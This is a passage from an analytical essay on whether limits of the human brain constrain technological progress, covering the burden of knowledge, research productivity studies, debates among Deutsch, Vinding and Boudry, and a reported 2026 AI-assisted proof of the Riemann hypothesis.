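McGinn's candidates are also mostly philosophical problems, such as consciousness and free will. Rees's worry about complexity is more relevant to technology. He thinks biologists face a harder problem than cosmologists because living things have so many interacting parts. If a disease depends on thousands of genes that all affect each other, there may be no explanation short enough for a person to understand. That could slow medicine down, although a machine that predicted which drug would work might make an explanation unnecessary. But Rees says most fields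 have a long way to go before they reach such a limit, so he doesn't support the view that science has already reached it.

### The burden of knowledge

Zheng and Meister calculate that a person who took in 10 bits every second for 100 years, without sleeping, would acquire less than 4 gigabytes. Meanwhile, the amount a person must learn before reaching the frontier of a field keeps growing, which economists call the burden of knowledge. The burden of knowledge has more evidence behind it than any other part of the case.

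The idea comes from Benjamin Jones's *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"* (2008). Jones points out that a company can buy a machine or a patent, but not the knowledge in a physicist's head. Every child starts with almost no knowledge and learns at a limited rate. Newton said that he saw further by standing on the shoulders of giants. Jones adds that people must first climb the giants' backs, which takes longer as knowledge accumulates.

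Future inventors can cope by studying for longer, which leaves them less of their working lives for inventing. Or they can learn a narrower field, which means they can do less alone and need colleagues who know the rest. Jones gives the microprocessor as an example. Ted Hoff had the idea and developed it with Stan Mazor, but neither really knew how to turn the design into a working chip, whereas Federico Faggin did.

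Jones looked for these responses in 2.1 million American patents from 1975 to 1999 and found all of them:

- The average number of inventors on a patent rose from 1.73 to 2.33, and it rose in every one of 36 areas of technology.
- Inventors working alone became more specialised. The chance that an inventor's next patent would be in a different field fell by about 6% a decade.
- The age at which people got their first patent rose by about 0.66 years a decade.

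The figure for age is the weakest. Patents don't list birthdays, so Jones looked up names and postcodes on a public website and found birthdays for about 56,000 inventors. Patents gave postcodes only for inventors who had not yet signed over their patent rights, which leaves out most inventors with corporate employers. The increase is also small, at 0.66 years a decade. Over a century, that would delay the first patent by 6.6 years, less than a fifth of a career that runs from 29 to 65. If the burden of knowledge does serious damage, most of it must come from narrower expertise.

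Patents for drugs had 2.91 inventors on average and patents for amusement devices had 1.41, as you would expect if there is more to learn about drugs. But Jones was surprised to find that inventors in nearly every field got their first patent at about age 29. Jones explains this by career choice. If one field required many more years of study for the same reward, fewer people would enter it, and those who did would face less competition and earn more. People keep moving between fields until the rewards even out, and at that point it pays to study for about as long in one field as in another. Those in the harder field then have to specialise more.

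Bigger teams could have other causes, such as cheap flights and email. Jones accepts that each trend has other possible explanations, but argues that the combination is hard to explain without a growing burden of knowledge. If people studied for longer while the amount to learn in each field stayed the same, they should end up knowing more fields, but they know fewer. This is a good argument, though competition for jobs might also push people into long and narrow training.

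Later work has mostly tested parts of this argument. Ajay Agrawal, Avi Goldfarb and Florenta Teodoridis used the collapse of the Soviet Union for one such test, which Matt Clancy describes in *What's New Under the Sun*. Soviet mathematicians had been far ahead in some areas, and much of their work had been hard to get in the West. When it became available, Western mathematicians in those areas suddenly had more to learn. The three economists found that teams grew more in those areas than in others, as Jones would predict. This is closer to an experiment than anything in the patent data, but it measures how mathematicians organise their work, not whether they made discoveries more slowly.

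Christopher Esposito thinks economists may exaggerate the burden. He told UCLA Anderson Review that ideas go out of date, so new inventors don't have to learn everything their predecessors knew. An electrical engineer can skip most of what people once knew about vacuum tubes. Jones also allows that a scientific revolution can replace a mass of complicated knowledge with something simpler.

A study of 12.5 million researchers, published in *Science* in 2026, found that scientists are most likely to produce disruptive work early in their careers. The Jerusalem Post reports that with each year of a career, the papers a scientist cites are about a month older on average. James Evans, who worked on the study, says in the University of Chicago's *New research shows scientific innovation narrows as scientists age* that an ageing workforce produces fewer new ideas. Long training could therefore do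 more harm than Jones assumed, if it takes up people's most original years. But researchers usually count a career from the first publication, so someone who starts late might still have those original years, just later in life. The study also measures disruption by citations, which has the problems described earlier.

The burden of knowledge explains why the limit could tighten over time, which the brain-limit claim alone did not. A brain of fixed ability can hold research back more every decade if there is more to learn. Suppose that an invention requires three subjects, and that in 1900 one clever person could master all of them. If each subject is three times as large by 2000, an equally clever person can master only one. The invention is still possible, but now three people have to find each other, explain their subjects to each other and notice a connection that one person could once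 have noticed alone.

It doesn't explain a slowdown, however, and Jones didn't intend it to. In his model, the long-run growth rate of productivity is

$$\frac{1-d}{1-k+bs}\times n$$

where *n* is the growth rate of the number of researchers and *d* is how much they duplicate each other's work. Existing technology can make new ideas easier to find, in which case *k* is positive, or harder, in which case it is negative. Expertise narrows at a speed *s* as technology advances, and *b* is how much this narrowing hurts. Suppose that *n* is 2% a year and that *d* and *k* are zero. If narrowing does no harm, productivity grows by 2% a year. If *b* times *s* equals 1, it grows by 1%.

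The burden halves growth to 1% in this example, and growth stays there as long as the number of researchers keeps rising at the same rate. Jones uses the model to explain why growth didn't speed up during the 20th century even though the number of researchers soared. Growth would slow only if something else changed, such as the number of researchers growing more slowly or expertise narrowing faster, but Jones's data show a fairly smooth trend.

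The timing also fits poorly, because teams kept growing and specialisms kept narrowing through the mid-1990s, when American productivity growth doubled. Showing that the brain's limits caused the slowdown would take evidence that progress slowed most in the fields where the burden of knowledge grew fastest, after allowing for money and incentives, and none of the work above provides it.

The formula also shows why growth figures can't settle the question. A shortage of easy discoveries lowers *k* and narrower expertise raises *b* times *s*, but both make the bottom of the fraction larger, so we can't tell them apart from the statistics. The distinction matters for AI because a machine that had mastered every subject would remove the burden of knowledge but would not make easy discoveries less scarce.

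### How machines would differ

*Superintelligence* (2014), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, gives the standard list of advantages that machines could have over brains. The hardware advantages are faster, more reliable and longer-lasting parts, faster signals, larger memories and more room to grow. The software advantages are that people can edit a program, copy it, add new abilities to it and let its copies share what they have learned. Today's systems have several of these advantages, and the rest are still conjecture, some more than others.

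Computers are faster than brains, but the advantage is easy to exaggerate. Bostrom compares neurons, which fire at most about 200 times a second, with processors that run at 2 billion cycles a second, a ratio of ten million. But a language model needs an enormous number of those cycles to produce each word, while the brain's neurons all work at the same time. By the calculation used for the typist, a model that writes 50 words a second would produce 250 bits per second. That is 25 times the typist's rate, an impressive advantage but far smaller than ten million. Zheng and Meister mention that programs may play in tournaments of the computer game StarCraft only if they slow down to a rate of actions that humans can manage. They add that machines will excel at every human task "simply because their computing power doubles every two years". That conclusion is hasty, since many tasks depend on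 something other than computing power.

Size also limits the brain. A brain has to fit in a skull and runs on about 20 watts, while a large data centre can fill several buildings and draw millions of times as much power. Signal delays, which are a problem for elephants, matter less in a data centre. Even a fast axon needs about a millisecond to carry a signal across a human brain, and light in a glass fibre travels 200 kilometres in that time. Engineers can therefore keep adding chips far beyond the size at which a brain would become unworkable, although chips also have to wait for data from each other and the electricity bill keeps rising.

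Memory is the AI advantage most relevant to the burden of knowledge. Someone who read for eight hours a day for 50 years, at 250 words a minute, would get through about two billion words. Developers train large language models on trillions. One system can therefore cover chemistry, tax law and Hungarian grammar, which no person has time to do. It can also work with hundreds of thousands of words of text at once, while human working memory holds only a handful of items. But models don't master everything they cover. They recall some of it poorly, and a model that has read two literatures may not notice that one answers a question in the other.

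Copying is the clearest example of how AI could remove the limit. Each new physicist takes about 25 years to produce. Once a company has trained a model, it can run as many copies as it has chips for, and each copy starts with everything the original learned in training. The learning that Jones compares to climbing up giants' backs therefore has to happen only once. The drawback is that each copy also starts with the same mistakes.

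Machines share new learning less easily than Bostrom imagined. When one copy of an AI works something out during a task, the others learn it only if that copy writes the result down for them or the developer trains it into the next version. Writing it down is essentially what human scientists do when they publish, only much faster. Training reaches every copy at once, but it takes time and money. Direct sharing of memories between copies is still mostly conjecture.

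The idea that an AI can be edited is also partly conjecture. Developers already change models by training them further, in a way nobody can change a brain. But they only partly understand how the numbers inside a model produce its behaviour, so they can't yet rewrite its reasoning directly, as a programmer would fix a faulty line of code.

The most speculative possibility is that machines might think thoughts that people can't. Bostrom distinguishes this from greater speed or numbers, since a million fast copies of a dog's mind would still have a dog's limits. If McGinn and Rees are right, getting past the human limit would require such a mind, and it is hard to see how anyone would confirm that one exists. If people could follow a machine's explanation of its discovery, the discovery was within human reach, however long they would have taken to make it themselves. If they couldn't follow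 it, they could judge the machine only by whether its predictions came true and its inventions worked.

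## The case that tools and cooperation already carry us past the brain's limits

The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Michael Vlerick and the physicist Taner Edis agree that an unaided human brain can't do much, but they argue in *The end of science* that hardly anyone does science with one. Scientists work with paper, instruments, equations and each other, and they keep inventing new aids. The physicist David Deutsch goes further and holds that humans can understand anything any mind can. The philosopher Magnus Vinding argues on more economic grounds that individual brainpower is only one of many things technological progress needs.

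### Accurate theories that nobody can picture

A tesseract, the four-dimensional version of a cube, has 16 corners, 32 edges and 24 square faces. Mathematicians can work this out, but they can't picture a tesseract the way anyone can picture a cube. Boudry and colleagues call working it out representational access and picturing it imaginative access.

Quantum mechanics is their main example. The theory gives each possible result of a measurement an amplitude, a number that can be negative or involve the square root of −1. Squaring the amplitude's size gives the probability of that result. If a particle can reach the same spot by two routes, physicists add the amplitudes before squaring. Suppose the amplitudes are 0.5 and −0.5. Either route alone would give a probability of 0.25, but with both open the total is zero, and the particle never arrives there. Nothing in everyday life prepares people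 for the idea that opening a second route can stop a particle from arriving.

Physicists don't agree on what quantum mechanics describes. They can replace its amplitudes with Wigner functions, which look like ordinary probabilities except that some are negative, and get exactly the same predictions. Still, with practice they develop a feel for the theory, and an expert often senses that an answer is wrong before finding the mistake. Metaphors help, and people can build one on another. Newton explained orbits by imagining a cannonball fired from a mountaintop, and Ernest Rutherford later compared the atom to the solar system. Rutherford's picture was wrong, but students still use it as a step towards a better one.

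This creates a problem for Colin McGinn, who argues that humans can never understand how the brain produces consciousness. If quantum mechanics is also beyond human understanding, then people can have an extremely accurate theory of something they can't understand, and build devices with it. If it isn't, then feeling baffled by consciousness is weak evidence that we can never understand it, because people feel baffled by quantum mechanics too. This is a good answer to the argument from bafflement, but it doesn't answer McGinn's other argument, that neither introspection nor the senses can show people the link between brain and mind.

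A more extreme example came from mathematics in November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, worked with the company's AI model Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) reports that the proof is 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and that no human has read it through. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard said: "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true." By contrast, physicists wrote quantum mechanics themselves and can follow each calculation.

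Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that people should be able to share a proof and learn from it, and that the AI's proof falls short of this. An engineer who only needs the theorem to be true can ignore that objection. It matters more to mathematicians, who often find new theorems by understanding why earlier ones hold.

The unreadable proof doesn't show that human minds have reached a limit, though. Alpöge first gave its length as over 250,000 pages, then admitted that he had made it long as a joke. Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that the real length is about 60,000 pages, and that Alpöge expects most of it to be unnecessary. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) also describes how experts unpacked an AI proof of a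 weaker statement.

### How people extend their minds

Instruments turn things people can't sense into things they can, as a Geiger counter turns radiation into clicks. Writing stores more than anyone could remember. Mathematics lets people reason about shapes they can't imagine, and working together lets a group understand what none of its members could alone. Probably no single scientist understands every detail of the 2012 discovery of the Higgs boson, a subatomic particle, but the scientists who worked on it collectively do.

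Boudry and colleagues rely most on the fact that people can combine these aids. Ten aids allow 1,023 different combinations, and an eleventh raises that to 2,047. Most would be useless, but nobody can say in advance which ones would be useful.

In The Conversation, Boudry imagines alien anthropologists who visited Earth 40,000 years ago and underestimated humans because they didn't allow for the tools we would invent. The aliens found an ape with no writing or mathematics, whose eyes detected only a narrow band of light and whose brain had evolved to deal with medium-sized objects. They reported that most of the cosmos was beyond its understanding, but its tools have since extended what it can understand, even though its brain has stayed much the same.

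The story is a strong reply to the argument that humans can't understand something just because they didn't evolve to. But it relies on a record of obstacles people got past, which can't include truths that nobody has ever thought of. Boudry and colleagues accept that some parts of reality may remain beyond human understanding.

Boudry and colleagues also think a soft cap is more likely than a hard one, and they quote Max Planck, a founder of quantum mechanics, who thought every advance in science makes the next task harder. For technology, this is a large concession, because the brain-limit claim only needs a soft limit. Its defenders can accept everything Boudry and colleagues say about tools. They can agree, for example, that collaborators extend a mind, since the burden of knowledge means people need more and more of them. *The end of science* therefore makes a good case against a hard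 cap but hardly any case against a soft one.

### Who has to prove what

Boudry and colleagues say that anyone who calls a problem permanently closed to human understanding must show that no possible combination of aids, including ones that don't exist yet, would bring people closer to solving it. To show that humans can't understand consciousness, McGinn would also need to know what it is, how the human mind works and why the mind can't grasp it.

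People can sometimes prove this kind of impossibility. In 1837 Pierre Wantzel proved that nobody can divide every angle into three equal parts with only a compass and an unmarked ruler, however clever they are. The proof works because the rules fix the tools in advance. The task becomes possible if the ruler has two marks on it. McGinn's position is harder to defend because nobody has fixed the tools people may use to study consciousness.

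The demand is fair to make of McGinn, who says that humans will never solve the problem, but not of Martin Rees, who says only that some truths are probably beyond us and doesn't claim to know which. Nobody could meet it, though, because nobody knows what people will invent. McGinn's failure to meet it is a reason to keep working on consciousness, but it doesn't make success more likely.

### Deutsch's universal explainers

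Deutsch thinks nothing is closed off to human minds. In the interview *David Deutsch*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked him why AI would not be fundamentally more intelligent than people. Deutsch started from Alan Turing's discovery that a general-purpose computer can run any program that any other computer can, given enough time and memory. He says the brain is such a computer. If so, its hardware can differ from a better mind's only in speed and memory, and people can add to both. If someone builds a computer that thinks faster than a brain, people can use the same technology to speed up their own thinking.

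Deutsch argues that no idea needs a special kind of brain, because any part of a brain takes in signals and sends out others, so an artificial device that computed the same signals could replace it. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he compares believing that some truths would stay incomprehensible to humans, no matter how much computing power they had, to believing in the supernatural.

Patel pointed out that, in a literacy survey, more than a fifth of American adults couldn't total a bank deposit slip, and asked whether they could have invented the theory of quantum computing. Deutsch said that in principle they could, unless they had brain damage. He said they lack the knowledge and a reason to acquire it, like someone who would like to speak Mandarin but will never want it enough to learn.

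Readers of the book raise two better objections in *David Deutsch on universal explainers and AI*, an online discussion. One is that a brain's memory is finite, and a big enough difference in quantity becomes a difference in kind. Zheng and Meister estimate that a person can take in less than 4 gigabytes in a lifetime. If so, nobody could take in an explanation that needs 10 gigabytes and can't be shortened. Deutsch would answer that people can upgrade their brains, but Patel doubts that this is easy, and nobody can do it yet. A notebook adds storage, but a person still has to read its contents at the same slow rate.

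The other, more serious objection to Deutsch is that computing something isn't the same as understanding it. A patient child could carry out the steps of a physics program by hand and get the right answer without knowing what it meant. Turing's result is about running a program that someone supplies, but a scientist has to come up with the explanation, and no one has proved that human brains can come up with every explanation.

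John Horgan, in Scientific American, accuses Deutsch of contradicting himself by wanting science to solve the deepest mysteries and never run out of them. These wishes don't contradict each other, because science could solve any given mystery and still have deeper ones left, just as anyone can count past any given number and still have larger ones left.

On Deutsch's view, AI could bring faster thought but no new kind of understanding. He guesses that any true AI would be "a general-purpose explainer", as he describes people, so people could learn to explain whatever it could. He does not think that improving today's systems will produce such an AI. According to Clifford Siskin's *Knowledge Creation and its Risks*, one point of a talk by Deutsch was that progress in AI is not progress in artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with the full range of human thought.

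In 2025 Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, suggested a test to Deutsch in which a future model solves quantum gravity, the problem of uniting quantum mechanics with general relativity, and explains why it chose that problem and how it found the answer. Deutsch agreed that this would be convincing evidence of general intelligence, according to The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story*. The Riemann proof would not pass this kind of test, because it came with no readable explanation and mathematicians had chosen the problem long before.

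The proof does fit the prediction that AI would bring faster thought of a familiar kind. In March 2026 the mathematician Terence Tao thought that solving such a problem would probably take either new mathematics or a connection between fields that nobody had linked before. Tony Zador writes in *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof* that the proof seems to rely on familiar kinds of mathematics, judging by what experts have worked out so far. He compares Claude's approach to that of Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997 by searching further ahead than any person could. This is only a first impression, as nobody has read the whole proof.

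But if Zador is right, faster thought of the same kind was enough to answer a question that people had failed to answer for 167 years. If a problem would take one person 1,000 years of thinking, a machine that thinks 1,000 times as fast would solve it in a year, without any ideas that a person couldn't have had. So even if Deutsch is right that the brain has no hard cap, AI could still remove the soft cap set by how fast people think.

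### One bottleneck or many

In 2022 Vinding described two models of technological progress. In the first, individual cognitive ability is by far the main bottleneck. Once machines surpass people at enough mental tasks, they improve themselves, and the economy starts doubling every few months or weeks. I. J. Good and Nick Bostrom hold similar views. In the second model, which Vinding prefers, cognitive ability is one bottleneck among many, along with energy, materials, factories and instruments. Machines keep overtaking people at one task after another, and growth continues much as before.

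Vinding presents these as the two ends of a range, and the range is wide. An economy that doubled every two months would grow by 6,300% a year. One that grew by 30% a year would grow about ten times as fast as today's world economy, but still far more slowly than in the first model. Someone can reject explosive growth and still expect AI to change the growth rate a great deal.

Vinding supports the second model by arguing that progress depends on a network of tools, of which human minds are one part. If combustion engines or telephones had vanished in 1950, for example, economic growth would have stopped until people reinvented them. That is true, but engines and minds can both be necessary for progress without being the bottleneck.

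Vinding's historical argument is better. Human brains have not grown in the past 20,000 years, and some groups back then may have had brains 15 to 20% larger than today's average. Yet by rough estimates, income per person had risen by only half by 1500. It then rose more than tenfold by 1950. Brains stayed the same, so they can't have caused that increase. The changes were in people's tools and in the culture that let them build on each other's work.

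One weakness is that the number of brains also grew. The population multiplied thousands of times between 20,000 years ago and 1500, and more than fivefold again by 1950. So the total amount of thinking grew as tools improved, and we can't tell from history alone which mattered more.

A bigger weakness is that something that never changes can become the bottleneck once everything else has grown. The harmonic mean from Benjamin Jones's work shows how. Keep thinking fixed at 1 and let tools improve:

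| Thinking | Tools | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 100 | 1.98 |
| 10 | 100 | 18.2 |

The first hundredfold improvement in tools makes progress 50 times as fast, and the second slightly less than doubles that speed. After that, only better thinking helps much. A historian in the third row would see that tools had produced nearly all past gains, but would be wrong to expect similar gains from the next set. These numbers are not evidence that the world is in the third row, but Vinding's history is consistent with that possibility.

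Vinding also points out that world economic growth has slowed since the 1960s, while computers became far better than people at calculation. If thinking were the main bottleneck, growth should have sped up. Slower population growth explains part of the slowdown, and growth might have slowed even more without computers.

The main reply is that calculation was never the scarce part of thought. Before electronic computers, observatories hired clerks to do their sums, but people who knew which sums were worth doing were much harder to find. Similarly, computers had checked trillions of cases of the Riemann hypothesis by the early 2000s, and every one agreed with it, but this gave mathematicians no proof.

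Vinding had considered a version of this reply, in which growth takes off only when machines master the right skills, such as planning or writing code. He doubted it because better hardware depends heavily on existing hardware. He also asked why the next mental skill machines mastered should matter more than calculation had.

### Vinding's case after four years of AI progress

In mathematics, at least, that question now has an answer. Decades of superhuman calculation by computers did not settle the Riemann hypothesis, but a machine that could reason helped to prove it. The record of calculators and early computers is therefore a poor guide to what reasoning machines can do, and this part of Vinding's case has weakened the most.

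Vinding's timing looks wrong too. In the model he preferred, machines would take many decades or even centuries to surpass the human abilities that matter most for growth. He later added that he expected AI progress to slow within a few years as developers ran short of money and training data. Instead, machines went from struggling with school mathematics to proving the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous conjecture in mathematics, in about four years. Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, thinks people will remember the proof as the moment they realised that AI had overtaken them in arguably the hardest kind of mental work. The proof surprised experts too. In October 2026, five weeks before it came, Tao still thought the problem was beyond current AI, according to Zador, and guessed that people and AI together might make further progress on it around 2050.

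The claim that there are many bottlenecks has held up much better. Mathematicians need no factories, clinical trials or particle accelerators, so the second model should do worst in mathematics. Growth in the wider economy has not accelerated sharply. American output per hour, for example, is still growing at close to its long-run average. This is weak evidence so far, because the most capable systems are very new and firms take years to reorganise around a technology.

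Even mathematics already has a new bottleneck, because machines can now produce proofs faster than people can understand them. In a lecture that McBurnett quotes, Tao said mathematicians should put less emphasis on generating proofs and more on "proof digestion", the work of explaining results, refereeing them and finding the right proof to replace the first one.

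## The case that problems get harder, and the case that markets fail

Most economists who study the slowdown compare the amount of research with the progress that follows, without discussing human intelligence. They disagree about why progress has fallen relative to research. Some think each improvement takes more work than the last. Others think firms invent as readily as they did in the 1970s, and that something other than invention is holding growth back.

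### More researchers, no more growth

A car company that builds a second factory needs more machines and workers, but it can reuse its designs. The economist Paul Romer built a theory of growth on this difference and later won a Nobel Prize for it. In his 1990 model, doubling the number of researchers doubles the economy's growth rate.

The economist Charles Jones (not Benjamin Jones) pointed out in 1995 that the number of US scientists and engineers doing research had risen from under 200,000 in 1950 to nearly a million in 1987, but the economy grew no faster. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) found the same pattern in all the industries, products and firms it examined.

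To calculate research productivity, "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" counts researchers by dividing research spending by the wage of a skilled worker. A laboratory that spends $10 million a year when skilled workers earn $100,000 counts as 100 "effective researchers", even if it spends half the money on equipment.

Their best-known example is the computer chip. Keeping transistor density growing at 35% a year took 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in 1971. Research productivity, meaning the growth rate divided by the number of researchers, therefore fell to one-eighteenth of its 1971 level, a decline of about 7% a year for 43 years. Each doubling of density took about 14% more researchers than the one before.

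Crops followed the same pattern. Asterisk reports that yields of the main American crops grew by about 1.5% a year between 1969 and 2009, while the research effort behind them rose sixfold to 24-fold, depending on the crop. Across the economy, research effort has risen 20-fold since the 1930s, while productivity growth has slowed. Bloom and his co-authors calculated that the United States has to double its research effort every 13 years to keep income per person growing at a constant rate, as Tom Relihan reported in *New ideas are getting harder to find*.

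The pattern is less clear in cancer research. The team compared the years of life saved by better treatment with the number of published studies. Since the 1970s, research productivity had fallen by a factor of 4.8 if they counted only clinical trials, but by a factor of just 1.2 if they counted all studies. Productivity had also risen between 1975 and the mid-1980s. Some fields apparently get easier before they get harder, perhaps because the first discoveries show people where to look.

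### Percentages or bushels

Measuring progress in percentages accounts for some of these results. Between 1980 and 2008, according to the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, American agricultural research stayed roughly constant and corn yields rose by a fairly steady 1.5 bushels an acre each year. For an acre that yields 100 bushels, that is a gain of 1.5%. After 28 years the acre yields 142 bushels, and the same 1.5 bushels is a gain of 1.1%. Research productivity has fallen by 30%, although researchers are adding as many bushels as ever. Some critics say that ideas in such a case haven't become harder to find at all. (Research aimed specifically at yields did grow a lot, by Bloom and colleagues' count, so corn may not be a perfect example.)

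The objection is stronger for chips. At one doubling every two years, chips were about three million times as dense in 2014 as in 1971, so the next doubling would add three million times as many transistors as the first did. An eighteenfold increase in researchers seems modest by comparison. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, a comment on the study, calls it odd to treat exponential growth as the normal case just because it is easy to write down.

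Bloom and colleagues partly agree, conceding that a more accurate title would have asked whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve. But measuring growth in percentages can't explain the whole decline in research productivity. If income per person grew by 2% a year from the 1930s to the 2000s, it rose about fourfold, so 2% growth added about four times as much income at the end as at the start. With 20 times as many researchers by the end, each added only about a fifth as much in absolute terms as a researcher had at the start. Across the whole economy, research does seem to have become less productive, though by much less than the headline figures imply.

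### The growth law

Charles Jones's 1995 model puts the idea that problems get harder into an equation, which Bloom's team later adapted:

$$g = c \times S^{\lambda} \times A^{-\beta}$$

- *g* is the growth rate of technology.
- *A* is the level of technology, such as transistor density or total factor productivity.
- *S* is research effort, in effective researchers.
- λ (lambda) is how much extra researchers add. If it is 1, doubling their number doubles growth. If it is 0.5, doubling their number raises growth by only 41%, because they duplicate each other's work.
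- β (beta) is how fast problems get harder. If it is 0, they never do, as in Romer's model. If it is 1, the same research effort produces half as much growth once technology has doubled.
- *c* is a constant that covers everything else, including how good the researchers are.

To keep growth constant, research effort has to rise fast enough to make up for the harder problems. Technology grows at the rate *g*, which makes problems harder at the rate β × *g*, so research effort has to grow at the rate (β/λ) × *g*. We can use this to compare chips with the whole economy:

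| | Growth of technology | Growth in research effort needed | β/λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chips | 35% a year | 7% a year | 0.2 |
| US income per person | 2% a year | 5.3% a year | 2.7 |

Problems in chip design got harder quite slowly for the amount of progress made, even though chips are the most famous example of problems getting harder. Doubling the density of a chip raises the research effort needed by 14%, while doubling income per person, which takes 35 years at 2% a year, raises it about 6.5-fold.

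If research effort stopped growing, growth would keep slowing but never stop, a soft cap like Boudry's quagmire. With λ at 1 and β at 2.7, growth of 2% a year would fall to 0.9% after 25 years, 0.5% after 50 and 0.3% after a century.

Harder problems can't explain a slowdown by themselves. Problems presumably got harder in the 19th century too, but growth sped up because far more people were working on them with better tools. To explain why growth slowed when it did, supporters of this view must also argue that research effort stopped growing fast enough. The figures are consistent with that. Research effort rose 20-fold between the 1930s and the 2000s, or a little over 4% a year, which by the same arithmetic can sustain growth of only about 1.6%. This is partly circular, though, because economists estimate β from the same growth figures they use it to explain.

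### Hard for anyone, or hard for us?

The growth law includes a number, β, for how fast problems get harder. Like Benjamin Jones's formula, it can't show whether they get harder because easy discoveries have run out or because people have too much to learn. If treatments for a disease cost more to discover every decade, an economist would calculate the same β in either case. Finding the next treatment might take thousands of experiments, which any mind would have to wait for. Or biologists might have already published enough to work out a cure, but in 40,000 papers that nobody has time to read, in which case the human mind is the limit.

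John Van Reenen, one of the study's economists, told Relihan that the burden of knowledge could be one reason for the trend, but that any hard limit to technological growth is a long way off. The research productivity figures are therefore consistent with the brain-limit claim but don't support it over its main rival.

### Inventions that happen only once

In *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016), the economist Robert Gordon attributes the difficulty of further progress to what is left to invent rather than to the limits of human intelligence. He argues that inventions from the century after 1870 changed daily life in ways that can't be repeated. Indoor plumbing, for example, meant that households no longer had to carry water from a well, a change that can happen only once. Electric light was also a one-time gain, as was the increase in travel speed from the horse to the jet airliner.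 Airliners today fly no faster than they did around 1960. Computers and phones have transformed communication and entertainment, but Gordon thinks they have done less to change how people eat, travel, heat their homes and keep clean.

Gordon's account fits the dates better than the brain-limit claim does, and it doesn't require any change in human intelligence. Productivity growth was fast while the great inventions were spreading, and it slowed in the 1970s, when most American homes already had them. The computer boom that began in the mid-1990s lasted only about ten years.

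Some technologies are also close to physical limits that even a superintelligence could not exceed. A large electric motor turns about 95% of the power it receives into motion, so a perfect one would use only about 5% less electricity. A wind turbine can capture at most 59.3% of the energy in the wind, because the air has to keep moving after it passes the blades. An ordinary silicon solar cell can turn at most about 29% of the energy in sunlight into electricity, and the best laboratory cells have passed 27%.

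But these ceilings apply to particular designs. Solar cells with a second material on top of the silicon, which catches light that silicon wastes, convert more than 30% of sunlight into electricity. Someone in 1850 could have shown that candles were nearly as good as they could get without learning anything about light bulbs. Gordon's list has a similar weakness, because nobody in 1870 could have written it. It correctly shows that the old inventions are used up, but it doesn't show how many new ones are left.

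### AI as a supply of researchers

If growth depends on ever more researchers, it will slow when the world runs out of people to recruit. Suppose 1% of workers do research today and the workforce stops growing. If research effort doubles every 13 years and comes only from people, 32% of workers will be researchers in 65 years, and all of them in under 90.

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, therefore expects stagnation by default in *Why it matters if "ideas get harder to find"*. He thinks three things could prevent it: a larger population, more people with a real chance to become innovators, especially in poor countries, and advanced AI. He thinks better institutions and culture might also help, but less. He compares innovators to miners, because they find ideas that someone else would otherwise have found later, and guesses that a modern Shakespeare would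 at best have a career like the screenwriter Aaron Sorkin's.

Karnofsky's argument for AI doesn't depend on the claim that human intelligence limits technological progress. It would work even if AI researchers were no cleverer than human ones, as long as it was cheap to make more of them.

The growth law gives a rough idea of how much AI would help. If AI multiplied research effort by ten, and effort then kept growing at its old rate, technological growth would jump, then drift back to 2% as problems got harder. Technology would end up a little over twice as advanced as it would otherwise have been. That gain is equal to about 43 years of ordinary progress, the time research effort would otherwise take to grow tenfold at one doubling every 13 years. Making each researcher ten times as able would raise *c* instead of *S*, but the result would be the same if λ is 1.

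AI could raise growth permanently if the number of AI researchers kept growing faster than the number of human researchers ever did, or if AI lowered β. The brain-limit claim matters for the second possibility. If half of β comes from people being unable to learn everything they need, a machine that could learn it all would halve β, and the same growth in research effort would sustain 4% a year instead of 2%. If β is high only because the easy discoveries are gone, the machine would get its one-time gain and then face the same difficulty as people.

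### The case that ideas are as plentiful as ever

Growth might slow even when ideas aren't scarce, although the arguments so far treat slow growth as a sign that they are. Asterisk gives an example from farming. Suppose plant breeders produce a better seed every year, but farmers don't buy it because they haven't heard of it or don't want to risk a harvest on it. Yields stop rising, and an economist who measures ideas by yields wrongly concludes that the breeders have become less productive.

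In *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) try to avoid this mistake by asking separately whether research still leads to ideas, which they measure by patents, and whether ideas still lead to growth. They used confidential census records to match American patents to nearly all private employers outside farming from 1977 to 2021. These firms' research spending almost tripled after inflation over that period, while growth in their sales per worker stayed roughly flat. This is the same puzzle that Bloom's team started from.

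They found no general decline in the first step. Patents per research dollar, adjusted for inflation, rose by about half. A firm that raised its research spending by 10% typically got about 2.5% more patents in the late 1970s and nearly 5% more by the mid-2010s.

Earlier studies found a decline partly because they looked at different firms. Among companies listed on the stock market, Fort and colleagues also find fewer patents per research dollar than in 1977. But manufacturers' share of patents fell from more than 70% in the 1970s to 30% in the 2010s, as software, telecoms and design firms patented more. Many of the newer patenting firms are small or private, so a study of big listed manufacturers would miss much of what these newer firms invent.

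More patents could just mean more trivial ones, so the team also counted breakthrough patents, which it identified by their wording. A patent scores highly if its text differs from earlier patents but resembles later ones, which suggests that other inventors used what it introduced. The top 5% of all patents since 1836 count as breakthroughs, including those for the telephone, the typewriter and frozen food. Breakthroughs per research dollar rose sharply during the computer and internet boom, then fell steeply, but ended the period higher than they began.

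That rise and fall may be the most useful result for reconciling the two sides. Fort and colleagues note that it is consistent with ideas getting harder to find as a technology matures, while basic research keeps opening up new technologies. In a smaller example from drug research, chemists now discover new building blocks for molecules less often, but they make up for it by combining the ones they have.

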